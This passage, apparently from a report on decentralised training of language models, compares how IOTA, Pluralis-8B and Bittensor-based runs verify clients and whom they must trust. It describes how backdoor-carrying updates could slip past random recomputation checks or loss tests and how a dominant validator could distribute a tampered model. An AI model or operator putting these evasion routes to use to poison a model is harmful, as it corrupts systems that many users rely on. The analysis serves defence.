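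*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking clients' calculations directly. A validator picks a client at random, repeats part of its work and compares the results. Clients do not know when they are being checked. Because they must train exactly as prescribed, the check could expose a change that adds a backdoor, even one that also improves the model on ordinary text and that Gauntlet's loss test would reward. It would miss changes within the tolerance that the comparison allows for small differences between machines, and it would accept a correct calculation on poisoned public text.

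Random checks also work better against clients that cheat to save computing power than against clients that attack the model. Suppose a validator checks each client in one of every 20 periods. A client that cheats all the time will soon lose its payment. A client that attacks in a single period has a 95% chance of escaping the check, and even if the validator catches it afterwards, the harmful update may already be in the model.

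### Who still has to be trusted

Opening a run to unknown clients does not remove the need for trust. It concentrates it in the parties that do the checking.

| Run or system | What a client must pass | Parties that must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience | Approval in advance | The organisers and the participants they approve |
| Covenant-72B | Tests of its updates | The validator that selects contributors |
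| IOTA | Repetition of its calculations | The validators and the central coordinator |
| Pluralis-8B | Checks of its machine and software | The Authorizer and the nodes that Pluralis operates |

In Pluralis-8B, the company's nodes ran the first and last stages of the model, calculated all the averages, and trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralised, although they hope to remove the need for central control. A malicious operator could have changed an average before returning it, just as the hospitals' contractor could.

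Bittensor uses several validators, which deposit tokens that they can lose if they misbehave. Their combined scores determine how much each client earns. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest deposit alone decided which clients contributed, and it also told new clients where to download the current model. Lidin and colleagues (2025) describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove. Under this design, an attacker that can afford the largest deposit could become that validator instead of having to deceive it, and then select its own clients or send new clients a tampered model.

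Clients in such a run can check more than the hospitals can. They can download one another's updates and the public training text, so they could repeat the loss tests and notice if the validator chose clients with poor results. They could also add up the selected updates and compare the result with the model the validator distributes. Neither check would expose a validator that favours clients whose updates score well on ordinary text and also contain a backdoor.
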